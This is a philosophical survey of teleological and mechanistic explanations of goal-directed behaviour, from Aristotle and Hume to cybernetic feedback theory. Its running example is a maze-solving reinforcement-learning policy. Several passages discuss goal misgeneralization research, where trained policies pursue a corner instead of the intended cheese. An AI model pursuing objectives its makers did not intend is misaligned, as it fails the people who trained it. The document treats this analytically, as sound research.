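# Teleological and mechanistic explanation of goal-directed behaviour in artificial systems

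## Explaining behaviour by its goal and by its mechanism

A teleological explanation of behaviour (from the Greek *telos*, an end) gives the outcome that the behaviour is for, as in "a swallow flies south to reach warmer country". A mechanistic explanation gives the parts of a system, their states, and the causal steps from one state to the next. Biologists use both, though teleological explanations have long made some of them uneasy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) lists four complaints that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr identified: teleology seems to need a special life-force, to put causes after their effects, to conflict with mechanism, and to credit things with minds that they lack. Nobody doubts that a computer program runs on ordinary causes, so the first complaint doesn't apply to programs, but the other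 three still do.

### A mouse in a maze

In an invented example, a program steers a mouse through mazes on a square grid. The maze is new each time, but the mouse always starts at the bottom left. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. After training, the mouse is moving right along the bottom corridor when it reaches a junction and turns left, toward the top of the grid. Why did it turn left?

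Most onlookers would say that the program moved left to get the cheese. A programmer could instead explain the move by describing the computation. The program receives the picture of the maze as a long list of numbers for the colours of its pixels. A neural network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. The sums go to another layer, which does much the same, and so on until the last layer produces a score for each possible move. The program always makes the move with the highest score, which in this case was "left". This explanation need not mention the cheese, although some of the pixels are yellow because the cheese is there.

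Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran nearly this experiment. They trained a network on a maze game altered so that the cheese always lay in the upper right corner, then placed the cheese at random. The network steered the mouse past the cheese and on to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the inside of a network from the same project. It has 3.5 million parameters, so a full mechanistic explanation of one turn by the mouse would run to millions of multiplications. No one could take that in, but researchers can describe parts of it in words. For example, about halfway through the network there are 128 small grids of numbers, and eleven of them have their high values where the cheese is.

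### The later outcome and the missing outcome

"To get the cheese" seems to explain the turn by something that has not happened yet. The cheese itself is an ordinary cause, since it is on the screen before the turn and its pixels are among the inputs. But the onlooker's explanation cites *getting* the cheese, which happens perhaps ten moves later. On David Hume's account and most accounts since, a cause comes before its effect, so getting the cheese cannot have caused the turn. This is the puzzle of the later outcome. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes a remark in which the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel traced the hostility to teleology to this point. He said that critics take teleology for the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization".

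Now suppose that an experimenter deletes the cheese just after the mouse turns left, so the mouse never gets it. An observer would still say that the mouse turned left to get the cheese, much as we say that a man went out to buy bread even if he found the shop shut. This is the puzzle of the missing outcome, in which the explanation still seems true even though there is no later event for it to refer to.

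Cases where the goal is never reached remove most of the force of the objection that goal explanations make a later event cause an earlier one. Tugby argues in *Teleology*, a short book on the metaphysics of ends, that a knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything, and if no cutting ever happens, it can't be the cause of anything earlier. The mouse allows a stricter version of the argument. Compare a run in which the cheese stays with one in which it vanishes after the mouse turns. Up to the turn, the two runs are identical in every pixel and every weight, so it would be odd if the turn had a different explanation in each. In the second run the mouse never gets the cheese, so getting it can't explain the turn. Getting the cheese therefore didn't produce the turn in the first run either. A sceptic can still deny that the goal statement was true in the second run, but that is hard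 to accept, since the truth of "it turned left to get the cheese" would then depend on what an experimenter does afterwards.

The question remains what makes the statement true when the goal is never reached. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls this the problem of failure and illustrates it with Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing comes. The crouch is consistent with the cat being after a mouse or after a bird. One could appeal to the cat's intentions to decide between them, but it is not obvious that one can do the same for a maze program. If the cheese is removed before the run, so that the picture contains none, the mouse may well turn left at the same junction, because in every training maze the way to the cheese was also the way to the corner. The turn itself therefore doesn't favour "to get the cheese" over "to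 reach the corner" as an explanation.

### Goals, functions and rewards

An outcome is any state of affairs that behaviour leads to, whether or not anyone wanted it. A goal is the outcome that behaviour aims at, even if it never comes about. This definition depends heavily on "aims", and much of the difficulty is in defining that word without using a related one.

A function is what a part is for. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. A single behaviour can have both a function and a goal, and the two can differ. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, which an experimenter can check with lamps, and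 that its function is to keep up their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but the goal and function would still differ. In the maze network, a layer that picks out walls has a function, but it does not follow that the layer has a goal.

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The eleven grids in the real maze network may represent where the cheese is, or their values may merely vary with its position. A high value in a square with no cheese would be a mistake in the first case but not the second.

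The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the method used to train the real maze networks. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes a loop in discrete steps. At each step the system receives some representation of the current state of its surroundings and takes an action, and one step later it receives a numerical reward and a new state. The system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its action in each situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a probability for each action given the situation. The invented program is the special case that puts all the probability on one move.

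A policy's value is the total reward it is expected to collect, with each reward multiplied by a fixed factor between 0 and 1 for every move after the first. Say the cheese brings a reward of 1 and the factor is 0.9. Cheese on the tenth move is then worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and cheese on the twentieth is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, so quicker routes score higher. Training uses runs the mouse has already made to adjust the weights so as to raise the average score over the training mazes. In the invented case, the weights then stay fixed, and no reward is among the immediate causes of the left turn.

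It is easy to confuse the reward used to train a system with the system's goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "goal" as another name for a reward function, which is convenient for proofs but leaves no separate word for what the trained system pursues. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, warns against this confusion. It argues that rewarding a system for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever inside the system recognises rubbish and goes after it, but the system need not come to value the reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the *intended objective*, which is what the system is rewarded for, from the *behavioural objective*, which is what the trained policy appears to pursue. Neither term settles whether a trained policy really has a goal or only appears to.

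Having a goal is also different from serving someone else's. The people who built the maze program may want a network that finds cheese, or a finished thesis, but those goals belong to the people. Tugby gives the examples of coat pegs and fridge magnets, which serve people's goals but have none of their own. A machine complex enough to have a goal may also have one that its makers did not intend. In 1950, Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two of the founders of the study of feedback machines, gave the example of a weapon that seeks victims its designer never meant it to seek.

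### What a good answer must do

An account of what makes "it turned left to get the cheese" true should pass four tests.

Any account of how the cheese relates to the turn must keep causes before their effects, so whatever causes the turn must be in place by the time it happens.

An account of goal-directed behaviour must allow for failure. A homing missile diverted by a decoy was still aimed at its original target, and a mouse can be on its way to cheese that it never reaches. If a system had only the goals it attains, such cases would be impossible by definition. But an account that allows for failure too easily could count almost any behaviour as an unsuccessful attempt at something.

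A teleological explanation must distinguish goals from side effects. Every run through the maze uses electricity, takes the mouse off the bottom row and ends the game, but none of these is a plausible reason for the left turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar requirement for theories of function, with the stock example that noses hold up spectacles but that is not their function. The requirement is harder to meet with trained networks, because a side effect may be as good a candidate as the goal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When they moved the coin, the network still ran the character to the end. Both "move right" and "go to the tall wall" would explain this, and the researchers had to run further tests before they could prefer the first.

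A goal statement must also help to predict what the system does when conditions change. As long as the cheese lies in the corner, "to get the cheese" and "to reach the corner" predict the same moves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze *non-distinguishing* when every policy that is best at reaching the corner is also best at getting the cheese. Training in such mazes can never count against a policy for heading to the corner. If the cheese is moved to the bottom right, the two statements predict different moves. One could also predict the mouse's route by running the network on the new maze, but a good goal statement gives predictions for mazes on which nobody has run the network.

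It is less clear how well such predictions work in practice than the invented case suggests. Mini and colleagues studied a network that had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five squares, and it followed neither simple rule. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse has to choose at some square between the cheese and the corner, always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances: the distance from the corner to the cheese, and the step and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the maze, and in particular that it tends to go to cheese that is nearby. That reading is reasonable, but one would also expect three distances to give an eleven-point improvement if the network had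 a collection of separate habits and "goal" were only a convenient word for some of them.

### The candidates

Philosophers, biologists and engineers have proposed quite different things as what makes a goal statement true:

- The designer's intention: a machine's goal is whatever its maker meant it to achieve.
- A way of looking: people find it useful to treat the system *as if* it had a goal, a view that Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, describes as the favourite since the eighteenth century.
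- A pattern of success: the system reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes (plasticity) and makes up for disturbances on the way (persistence), as thermostats and target-seeking machines do.
- Wright's formula: the behaviour occurs because it tends to bring the outcome about.
- Counterfactuals: the goal depends on what the system would do in other circumstances, for instance if the cheese lay elsewhere.
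- A history of selection or learning: earlier behaviour of the same kind had outcomes of a certain kind, and those past outcomes are why the system behaves this way now.
- An inner representation or program: something inside the system stands for the outcome, or encodes it, before the behaviour starts.
- A power: being directed at a goal is a real disposition of the system, which it has whether or not it ever shows it and which no description in purely mechanistic terms can replace.
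- An outside field: a larger structure around the system directs it, as a gradient of gene expression in an embryo directs the cells within it.

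## Final causes and Hume's account of cause, up to the 1920s

Aristotle gave the first detailed classification of causes, which included outcomes. He thought that people know a thing only when they have grasped the "why" of it, and he distinguished four kinds of answer. The material cause of a bronze statue is the bronze, and its formal cause is the shape. The efficient cause is whatever starts the change, here the sculptor. The final cause is what the thing is for. If a man walks for his health, health is the final cause of the walk. "Cause" may be a poor word for these answers. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, most scholars think that "explanatory factor" would be closer to Aristotle's Greek, and "cause" arrived only with the Latin translations. One can say that health explains the walk without saying that the man's future health makes him set out. Critics of final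 causes have mostly attacked the idea that a future outcome can bring about an earlier action.

### Spinoza's objection

In the appendix to Part I of his *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza complained that believers in final causes take causes for effects and effects for causes, and put last what by nature comes first. For example, people can live in a house only because someone has already built it, so living there is an effect of the building work. Yet anyone who says that the house was built so that people could live in it seems to treat the living as the cause. Tugby reports a suggestion that the familiar worry about backward causation started with the *Ethics*.

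In the preface to Part 4 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza gives the example of a man who wants to build a house because he has imagined the comforts of home life. The "being inhabited" that people call the final cause of the house is only this desire, which is "really the efficient cause". Shortly afterwards, Spinoza defines any end for the sake of which we do something as a desire. Because the desire comes before the house, the explanation doesn't need a later event to cause an earlier one. It also holds when the goal is never reached. If the man dies before the roof is on and nobody ever lives in the house, his desire still explains why the walls were built.

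Spinoza also tried to explain why people see final causes outside human affairs. They are aware of their desires but not of what causes them, so they begin their explanations with desires, and then look for a similar purpose behind the sun, the sea and their own teeth. He mocks this reasoning with the example of a stone that falls from a roof and kills a passer-by. Someone explains that the wind was blowing and that the man was on his way to a friend's. The believer in final causes asks why the wind was blowing just then, and why the sea had been rough the day before, and keeps asking until the other gives up and appeals to the will of God. Nobody knows every cause of the accident, but that is no evidence that the stone fell in order to kill the man.

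Scholars disagree about how far Spinoza's rejection of final causes went. Oliva, in *Spinoza’s critique of final causes*, argues that the preface to Part IV retracts nothing in the appendix, while Tugby notes that some recent scholars find some form of teleology even in Spinoza. On either reading, the preface clearly says that the desire produces the house.

Spinoza's account is harder to apply to the mouse in the maze. The programmers had desires before the mouse turned left, and these help to explain why the program exists. But they can't determine the program's goal, since a trained network may head for the corner when its makers wanted it to reach the cheese. If the desire has to be the program's own, we need a way to tell which weights or sums would count as a desire, and Spinoza, who was thinking of human builders, doesn't give one.

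### Hume's two definitions

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume asks what we observe when one thing causes another. For example, a billiard ball rolls up to a second ball, which moves off. In the section *Of Probability, and of the Idea of Cause and Effect*, Hume finds only two relations in such a case. The balls touch (contiguity), and the first ball moves before the second (priority). Where a cause seems to act at a distance, he presumes that a chain of causes fills the gap, each touching the next. He is sure that causation involves more than these two relations, because one thing can come just before another without causing it, but he can't find anything more in the collision.

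In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, Hume looks for the necessary connection between cause and effect in many collisions between two balls instead of one. Each collision is independent of the others, so repetition changes only the observer, who forms a habit of expecting the second ball to move. The regular pattern, which Hume calls constant conjunction, exists in the world, but the feeling that the second ball *must* move is in the observer's mind.

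Hume then defines cause in two ways. On the regularity definition, a cause is "An object precedent and contiguous to another", and everything that resembles the cause is related in the same way to something that resembles the effect. The psychological definition also requires the cause to come before the effect and be contiguous with it, but instead of the regularity it requires that the observer's idea of the cause "determines the mind to form the idea of the other".

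Hume restated the regularity definition in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) and added what he offered as a paraphrase, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if things had gone differently, and it is not equivalent to the regularity definition. Suppose the maze program prints "LEFT" beside the mouse just before every left turn, and at no other time. By the regularity definition, the message is a cause of the turn. It even passes a stricter test from the *Treatise*, in the section *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, that the same effect never arises except from the same cause. But the message has no effect on the mouse. The score for "left" produces both the message and the turn, so the mouse would still have turned if a fault had blocked the message. The counterfactual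 can also hold without the regularity. If nobody had clicked "start", the mouse wouldn't have turned left, but left turns do not regularly follow clicks on "start". In 1973 David Lewis built a theory of causation on the counterfactual.

The temporal priority of cause over effect matters most for goals, and Hume defends it rather badly. He argues that if even one cause could act at the instant it came into being, and so be simultaneous with its effect, every cause would have to. A cause that exists for a while before it acts must need something else to set it off, and so isn't the whole cause. But then each effect would also be simultaneous with its own effects, the whole chain would happen in one instant, and there would be no time. Hume told readers who were dissatisfied with this argument that the matter was "of no great importance", and Palmer, in *Hume on the Temporal Priority of Cause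 Over Effect*, reports that most commentators have dismissed it as confused.

Hume's requirement that a cause precede its effect matters for goals. If every left turn at a certain junction leads to cheese, and the mouse never gets cheese without such a turn, the conjunction is equally constant in both directions, and only the order in time settles which is the cause. Since Hume argues against simultaneous causes but says nothing about later ones, a believer in backward causation could complain that he had defined it away. That believer would still have to meet Hume's requirement that cause and effect be contiguous. If the mouse gets the cheese ten moves after the turn, the influence would have to pass back through the moves in between, and nobody who says that the mouse turned left to get the cheese means anything like that.

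### What Hume's account leaves for goals

Getting the cheese can't cause the turn, because a cause must come before its effect, and if the mouse never gets the cheese, there is no event to be conjoined with the turn. Hume therefore didn't need a separate argument against final causes. *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection* concludes that all causes are of the same kind, and that the old division into efficient, formal, material and final causes has no foundation, because anything with the right regular connection is an efficient cause and nothing else is a cause.

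Hume says in the *Rules* that "Any thing may produce any thing", and that only experience shows what does. A desire can therefore cause a movement, provided that desires of that kind regularly come before movements of that kind, and Hume thinks they do. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he describes a prisoner on the way to the scaffold who foresees his death as certainly from the constancy of his guards as from the working of the axe. While he still hoped to escape, the prisoner chose to work on the stone and iron of his cell rather than on the character of his gaoler. Hume says in the *Enquiry* that "The same motives always produce the same actions". Human behaviour looks less regular than that, and in the *Treatise* he attributes the exceptions to hidden causes. But a weaker regularity would be enough to make a wish for bread a cause of the walk to the shop, whether the shop is open or shut.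 Likewise, if the maze network has an internal state that regularly comes before moves toward cheese, Hume's account allows that state to be a cause of the moves, whatever it is called.

Past outcomes can be causes too. Reaching cheese in training led to changes in the mouse's weights before the turn. Hume also requires contiguity, so training that ended months ago can affect today's turn only through something that has lasted since then, in this case the weights. The mouse may reach cheese again in ten moves, which would be the same kind of event, but only the earlier events can have helped produce the turn.

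*Of the Idea of Necessary Connection* also rejects the distinction between a power and its exercise. If that is right, we can't say that the network was directed at the cheese because it had an unused power to reach it. Most people would object that a glass is fragile even if it never breaks. A Humean can reply that similar glasses have broken when dropped, and that calling this one fragile only means that it is like them. That reply works less well for a system that has run only once and is unlike any other.

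### Laws that mention outcomes

If laws are only regularities, there seems to be no reason a law couldn't refer to a later event. "This program always makes the move that leads to the cheese" might hold without exception, and one could then use it to predict the left turn. This raises the question of whether a Humean could also use it to explain the turn, without citing a desire or a history of training. Charles Taylor defended laws of roughly this form in 1964.

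The reply is that such a law describes a pattern in the program's moves but doesn't identify anything earlier that produced this one. Ducasse gives the reasoning in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, a short paper of the mid-1920s answering the psychologist E. R. Guthrie, who held that to explain an event is to assign it to a category. Ducasse objected that we don't explain why a man who has taken opium sleeps by saying that men who have taken opium always do. He argued that an explanation must add a further fact from which the event follows by a known law. For example, an apple fell because someone shook the tree, given that ripe apples fall when someone shakes the tree. "The program always does what leads to the cheese" puts the turn in a class of similar turns but adds no further fact.

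A strict Humean can't accept all of this argument. Ducasse insists that the law must state a connection, not just a conjunction. All ruminants have cloven hooves, for instance, so one might guess that an animal with cloven hooves chews the cud, but chewing the cud doesn't explain the hooves. For Hume, there is no connection in the objects beyond the conjunction. A Humean can still reject the outcome law as a causal explanation because it identifies no event before the turn.

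In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Perry considered the possible reply that laws work in both directions, so that the future fixes the present as much as the past does. For a falling body, one can work out an earlier speed from a later one, but the earlier speed doesn't depend on the later one. If the body starts from rest, its speed is *v = gt*, where *g* is a constant and *t* is the time since it began to fall. Its speed after two seconds can therefore be worked out from its speed after five. But after two seconds it is moving at about 19.6 metres per second whether it keeps falling or hits a ledge a moment later, because *t* counts only time that has already passed.

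Ducasse argues that an outcome doesn't explain the conditions it requires, though laws containing "only if" make it more tempting to think so. Suppose that the mouse gets the cheese only if it turns left. The cheese doesn't explain the turn, just as, in Ducasse's example, a plant's survival doesn't explain the moisture it needs. If a gardener watered the plant to keep it alive, the gardener's desire and belief would explain the moisture. They would explain it even if the belief that the plant needs water were false. Ducasse's other example is a hospital ward where every soldier has wounds only in non-vital organs, because the soldiers with worse wounds had died. A pious man mistook this for God's mercy.

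The outcome law can still be true and useful for prediction. One can also reword it to refer only to the present, as "whenever left is the way to the cheese, the mouse turns left". Left is the way to the cheese before the mouse turns, even if someone later takes the cheese away, so the reworded law puts no cause after its effect. But it still doesn't explain how a fact about a route across the whole maze affects the mouse's next move.

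### Purpose as tendency and as expectation

Perry wanted to study purpose as an objective phenomenon, but he rejected the easiest way to do so, which was to identify purpose with tendency. A moving body slows to rest, cooling water turns to ice, and the energy of the universe spreads out as heat. People find the end states of these processes striking, but the earlier stages no more happen for the sake of the end state than for any stage in between. Perry argued that an event happens for the sake of a sequel only if it takes place because it has that sequel rather than some other. Larry Wright proposed a similar formula half a century later.

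Systems that compensate for disturbances are a harder case. A candle flame bent by a gust recovers its shape only after the gust has gone, whereas a house with a thermostat counteracts a disturbance as it happens. If a cold wind lowers the temperature by three degrees, the furnace raises it by three while the wind is still blowing. Perry writes this as E + R = C, where E is the environment's effect, R is the system's response and C is a constant result. In the house, −3 + 3 = 0. He grants that the house really tends to maintain its temperature, and that it would not be nonsense to speak of purpose here. He thinks it makes no difference that people designed the thermostat, since such a mechanism might have arisen in nature.

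He denies that the furnace comes on *because of* the steady temperature. Given the rule, it comes on because of the cold. One of Hume's rules supports him: when two similar things have different effects, the difference must come from something in which they differ. Suppose the furnace runs today but stayed off yesterday, and the house was at 20 degrees on both days. The steady temperature can't explain the difference, but a change in the wind can.

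Perry provisionally defined an action as purposive when its agreement with the agent's expectation determines it. An expectation precedes the action and can be wrong, so this definition keeps causes before their effects and allows for failure. Ducasse set out a similar view in more detail. An act is purposive if the agent believes it will have a certain result, desires that result, and performs the act because of both the belief and the desire. A prospector who digs because he wants gold and thinks he will probably find some acts purposively even if he finds none. Ducasse assumes that a squirrel storing nuts neither believes they will keep it from starving next winter nor desires, at the time, not to starve then, so its storing is useful but not purposive. He also denies purpose to a water tank in which a ball float opens the intake whenever the level drops. He considers the process purely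 mechanical, and says that if we call the restored level an "end", we do so because we care about it.

Ducasse did not require consciousness, however. On his account, an act caused by belief and desire is still purposive even if someone describes that belief and desire entirely in terms of neurons and nerve currents. He concluded that mechanism and teleology are logically compatible. That seems right for the prospector, because nobody doubts that he has beliefs and desires. Ducasse remarks that behaviourists and their opponents seldom disagree about whether belief and desire are present, only about how to describe them. But people do disagree about whether the maze program has them. A belief about where the cheese is and a desire to reach it would account for the left turn, and so would a trained habit of moving toward the top-right corner. Ducasse offers no test for telling which of these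 a machine has.

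## Feedback machines and patterns of success, 1943 to 1961

Ducasse explained purposive acts by the agent's beliefs and desires, which is of little help with a machine if nobody can say whether it has any. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to do without beliefs and desires. They classified an object's behaviour by its externally observable output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and input (any outside event that changes the object), and deliberately left out its internal structure.

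Wiener was a mathematician, Bigelow an engineer and Rosenblueth a physiologist. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their 1943 paper to a wartime project in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and an intended one. Machines that do this already existed. Steam engines had speed governors in the nineteenth century, and *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a 1624 report that Cornelis Drebbel claimed to have invented a furnace that kept its fire at any desired heat. The paper's new claim was that one analysis of purpose covers machines, animals and people.

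### Purpose as control by the margin of error

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers nearly everything, so they narrow it in four steps.

| Kind of behaviour | What defines it | Example | Contrasting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The object supplies the energy of its own output | A torpedo | A thrown object |
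| Active and purposeful | One can interpret it as directed at a final condition | A target-seeking torpedo | A roulette wheel |
| Purposeful, with feedback | Signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is going on | A machine that follows a moving light | A snake striking at a frog |
| With feedback, and predictive | The object heads for where its target will be | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba following a source |

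Predictions also differ in order. A cat chasing a mouse only has to foresee the mouse's path, but someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo reaches one when it hits a ship. They deny that a clock's behaviour is purposeful, even though the clock is orderly and was designed for a purpose, because there is no final condition toward which its movement "strives". They define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that one may interpret as directed to a goal, and they admit that this definition is vague. They defend it with an example of human action. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the purpose and not the contraction of particular muscles,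 so, they argue, the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. That may be right about people, who usually know what they are trying to do, but it doesn't help someone watching a torpedo decide which final condition is its goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues use feedback to make the definition more precise. In positive feedback, part of a machine's output returns to its input and adds to it, as in some electrical amplifiers. In negative feedback, the returning signal holds back output that would otherwise go past the goal. The behaviour then depends at each moment on the margin of error, the difference between the object's present state and the goal. A snake's strike at a frog has no such control, because it is over before a signal from the eye could reach the muscles. They still count the strike as purposeful, presumably because the snake needed some signal from the frog before it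 started. They reserve "teleological" for behaviour that negative feedback controls while it is going on.

In this sense, they write, teleology "is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology". A torpedo that corrects its course and a shell that can't are equally deterministic. They blame teleology's bad reputation on the belief that it needs a cause later than its effect, and complain that people who gave up that belief also stopped studying purpose. But they offer no argument that feedback doesn't need later causes. They say causality is beyond the scope of their essay and recommend that students of purpose avoid it. An example can supply the argument.

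### A controller in numbers

Suppose that a machine moves a pointer along a scale. At each step it measures the pointer's position *x*, subtracts it from a stored setting *g*, and moves the pointer to

*x* + *k*(*g* − *x*).

The difference *g* − *x* is the error, and *k* sets how strongly the machine responds to it. If *g* is 20 and the pointer starts at 10, the first error is 10. With *k* = 0.5, the pointer moves by half the error, to 15. With *k* = 2.5, it moves by 25, to 35. The error is then −15, so the next move is −37.5, which takes the pointer to −2.5.

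| *k* | Positions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 |
| 2.5 | 10, 35, −2.5, 53.75 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, −2.5, −13.75 | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 |

Each error is the previous one multiplied by 1 − *k*, so the errors shrink only if *k* is between 0 and 2. With *k* = 0.5, the pointer gets arbitrarily close to 20 without ever reaching it. With *k* = 2.5, it swings more and more widely.

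The measured position, the setting and *k* determine the first move, and all three are in place before it begins. To check that the error signal affects the move, one can alter that signal alone. Suppose that a faulty sensor reads 4 too high. With the pointer at 10 it reads 14, so the machine computes an error of 6 and, with *k* = 0.5, moves the pointer by 3 instead of 5. The setting and the real distance to 20 are the same as before, so the move is shorter because the signal has changed.

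The same goes for *k* = 2.5, where there isn't even a later state of rest at 20 to act as a cause. It is hard to see how a merely possible run in which the pointer does come to rest at 20 could move the actual pointer, though a believer in later causes might appeal to one. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, thinks that causation of this kind is plausibly impossible.

There is good reason to call 20 the goal of the machine with *k* = 2.5, even though every step leaves it farther away. Each move starts toward 20 and goes too far, so the correction is in the right direction but too large. In the row for *k* = −0.5, the errors have the same sizes, but every move takes the pointer directly away from 20. Saying that the machine with *k* = 2.5 "is correcting toward 20" also explains why its pointer keeps changing direction.

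Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots a moving light, gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again and finally misses. They compare it with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient is clearly trying to drink. But the machine is a problem for their definition, because they say its badly damped feedback becomes positive instead of negative at some frequencies. If teleological behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback, the machine would stop being teleological just as it began to fail.

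### The exchange of 1950

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed a criticism by the American philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted how broad the 1943 definitions are. Under them, an object that stays still while others move around it counts as "behaving". They also leave "correlation" undefined, and in ordinary use two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, almost anything that supplies its own energy and ends up somewhere could be purposeful. A firework rocket that comes down in a pond ends in a definite spatial relation to the pond, but nobody would say that the pond was its goal. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

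Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted part of this. In 1943 their example of a machine designed for purposelessness had been a roulette wheel. In the reply, as Tugby notes, they seem willing to count a *weighted* roulette wheel as goal-directed, along with a magnetic compass. They could do so because they now held that systems can be more or less plastic and persistent. They also described how to look for a goal by putting the object in different situations and seeing whether its behaviour changes so as to reach the same result. This test doesn't depend on what the maker wanted, and it rules out the pond as my firework's goal, because a second rocket lit in another field wouldn't change its course to reach the pond.

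*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener in which a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it makes to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls are guiding it. The man has no reason to care if both cars would follow him equally well round every corner, but the difference might matter a great deal to someone who wants to explain the chase. A driver's hatred of the man would explain why this car is chasing this man, and one could expect the driver to get out and continue on foot.

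In his rejoinder Taylor admitted that he should have given his own account of purpose, and he gave one close to Ducasse's. He used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also pointed out that Perry had reviewed practically the same theory in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. He added that people don't need to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do, so observation can't be the whole basis of talk about purposes.

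His most lasting objection, which Tugby traces to the rejoinder, is that people sometimes search for things that do not exist. Tugby gives the example of scientists trying to discover a nonexistent element. The 1943 definition requires a final relation to another object or event, and here there is no object. The problem is worse if feedback consists of "signals from the goal", since a nonexistent goal sends no signals.

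The pointer machine suggests an answer to the objection. It compares the measured position with a number it already holds, and receives no signal from anything at 20 on the scale. A chemist could likewise compare each sample with a description of the element, and reject every sample, without any signal from the element. This answers the objection, but it requires something inside the system that represents the outcome, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had wanted to identify purposes without looking inside. Frederick Adams gave this kind of answer in 1979, suggesting that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature.

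### Plasticity and persistence

Between 1946 and 1961, several philosophers and biologists used the notions of plasticity and persistence to work out more carefully what it takes to reach the same outcome in different circumstances. The pointer with *k* = 0.5 is plastic because it approaches 20 from 10, 35 or −1,000. It is persistent because it returns toward 20 if someone pushes it off course.

R. B. Braithwaite, a British philosopher of science, concentrated on plasticity. He defined the "variancy" of a system's behaviour, for a given initial state and outcome, as the collection of every set of surrounding conditions in which the behaviour leads to that outcome. The behaviour is plastic if its variancy has more than one member. A maze program that brings its mouse to the top-right corner of a thousand different mazes has a variancy of at least a thousand members with respect to the corner.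 It has the same variancy with respect to using electricity, which happens in every maze too, so plasticity alone doesn't separate a goal from a side effect. Persistence helps a little, because a mouse that takes another corridor when someone blocks the usual one is making up for an obstacle on the way to the corner. But the detour also uses electricity, and ruling that out as the goal would require a disturbance that threatens the use of electricity without affecting the route.

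In a 1950 book, Gerd Sommerhoff looked instead at how a response comes to fit its circumstances. Perry's heated house illustrates his idea, which he called directive correlation. Cold air makes the house lose three degrees and, through the thermostat, makes the furnace add three. If the air had been colder, the house would have lost five degrees and the furnace would have added five. Each of these matched pairs leaves the house at 20 degrees, whereas a loss of three and a gain of five would not. The heat loss and the furnace's response are directively correlated with respect to the steady temperature, because the earlier weather determines both and would have produced a matched pair over a range of outdoor temperatures. This explains the fit by a cause that came first, even though the later indoor temperature may appear to be the cause.

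Ernest Nagel gave the fullest definition in 1961, which Tugby presents as follows. Let *S* be a system and *G* a state that is distinctive of it. The parts of *S* that matter for *G* are *A*, *B*, *C* and so on, and the state of *S* at any time is the list of their states. Suppose that *S* is in *G* at time *t*₀, and that one part then changes in a way that would take *S* out of *G* if the other parts stayed as they were. Nagel calls this change a primary variation. *S* is directively organised toward *G* if, when a primary variation within some range occurs, other parts change so that at a later time *t*₁ the system is in *G*, or at least heading for it. Adding the state of the environment to the list extends the definition to disturbances from outside.

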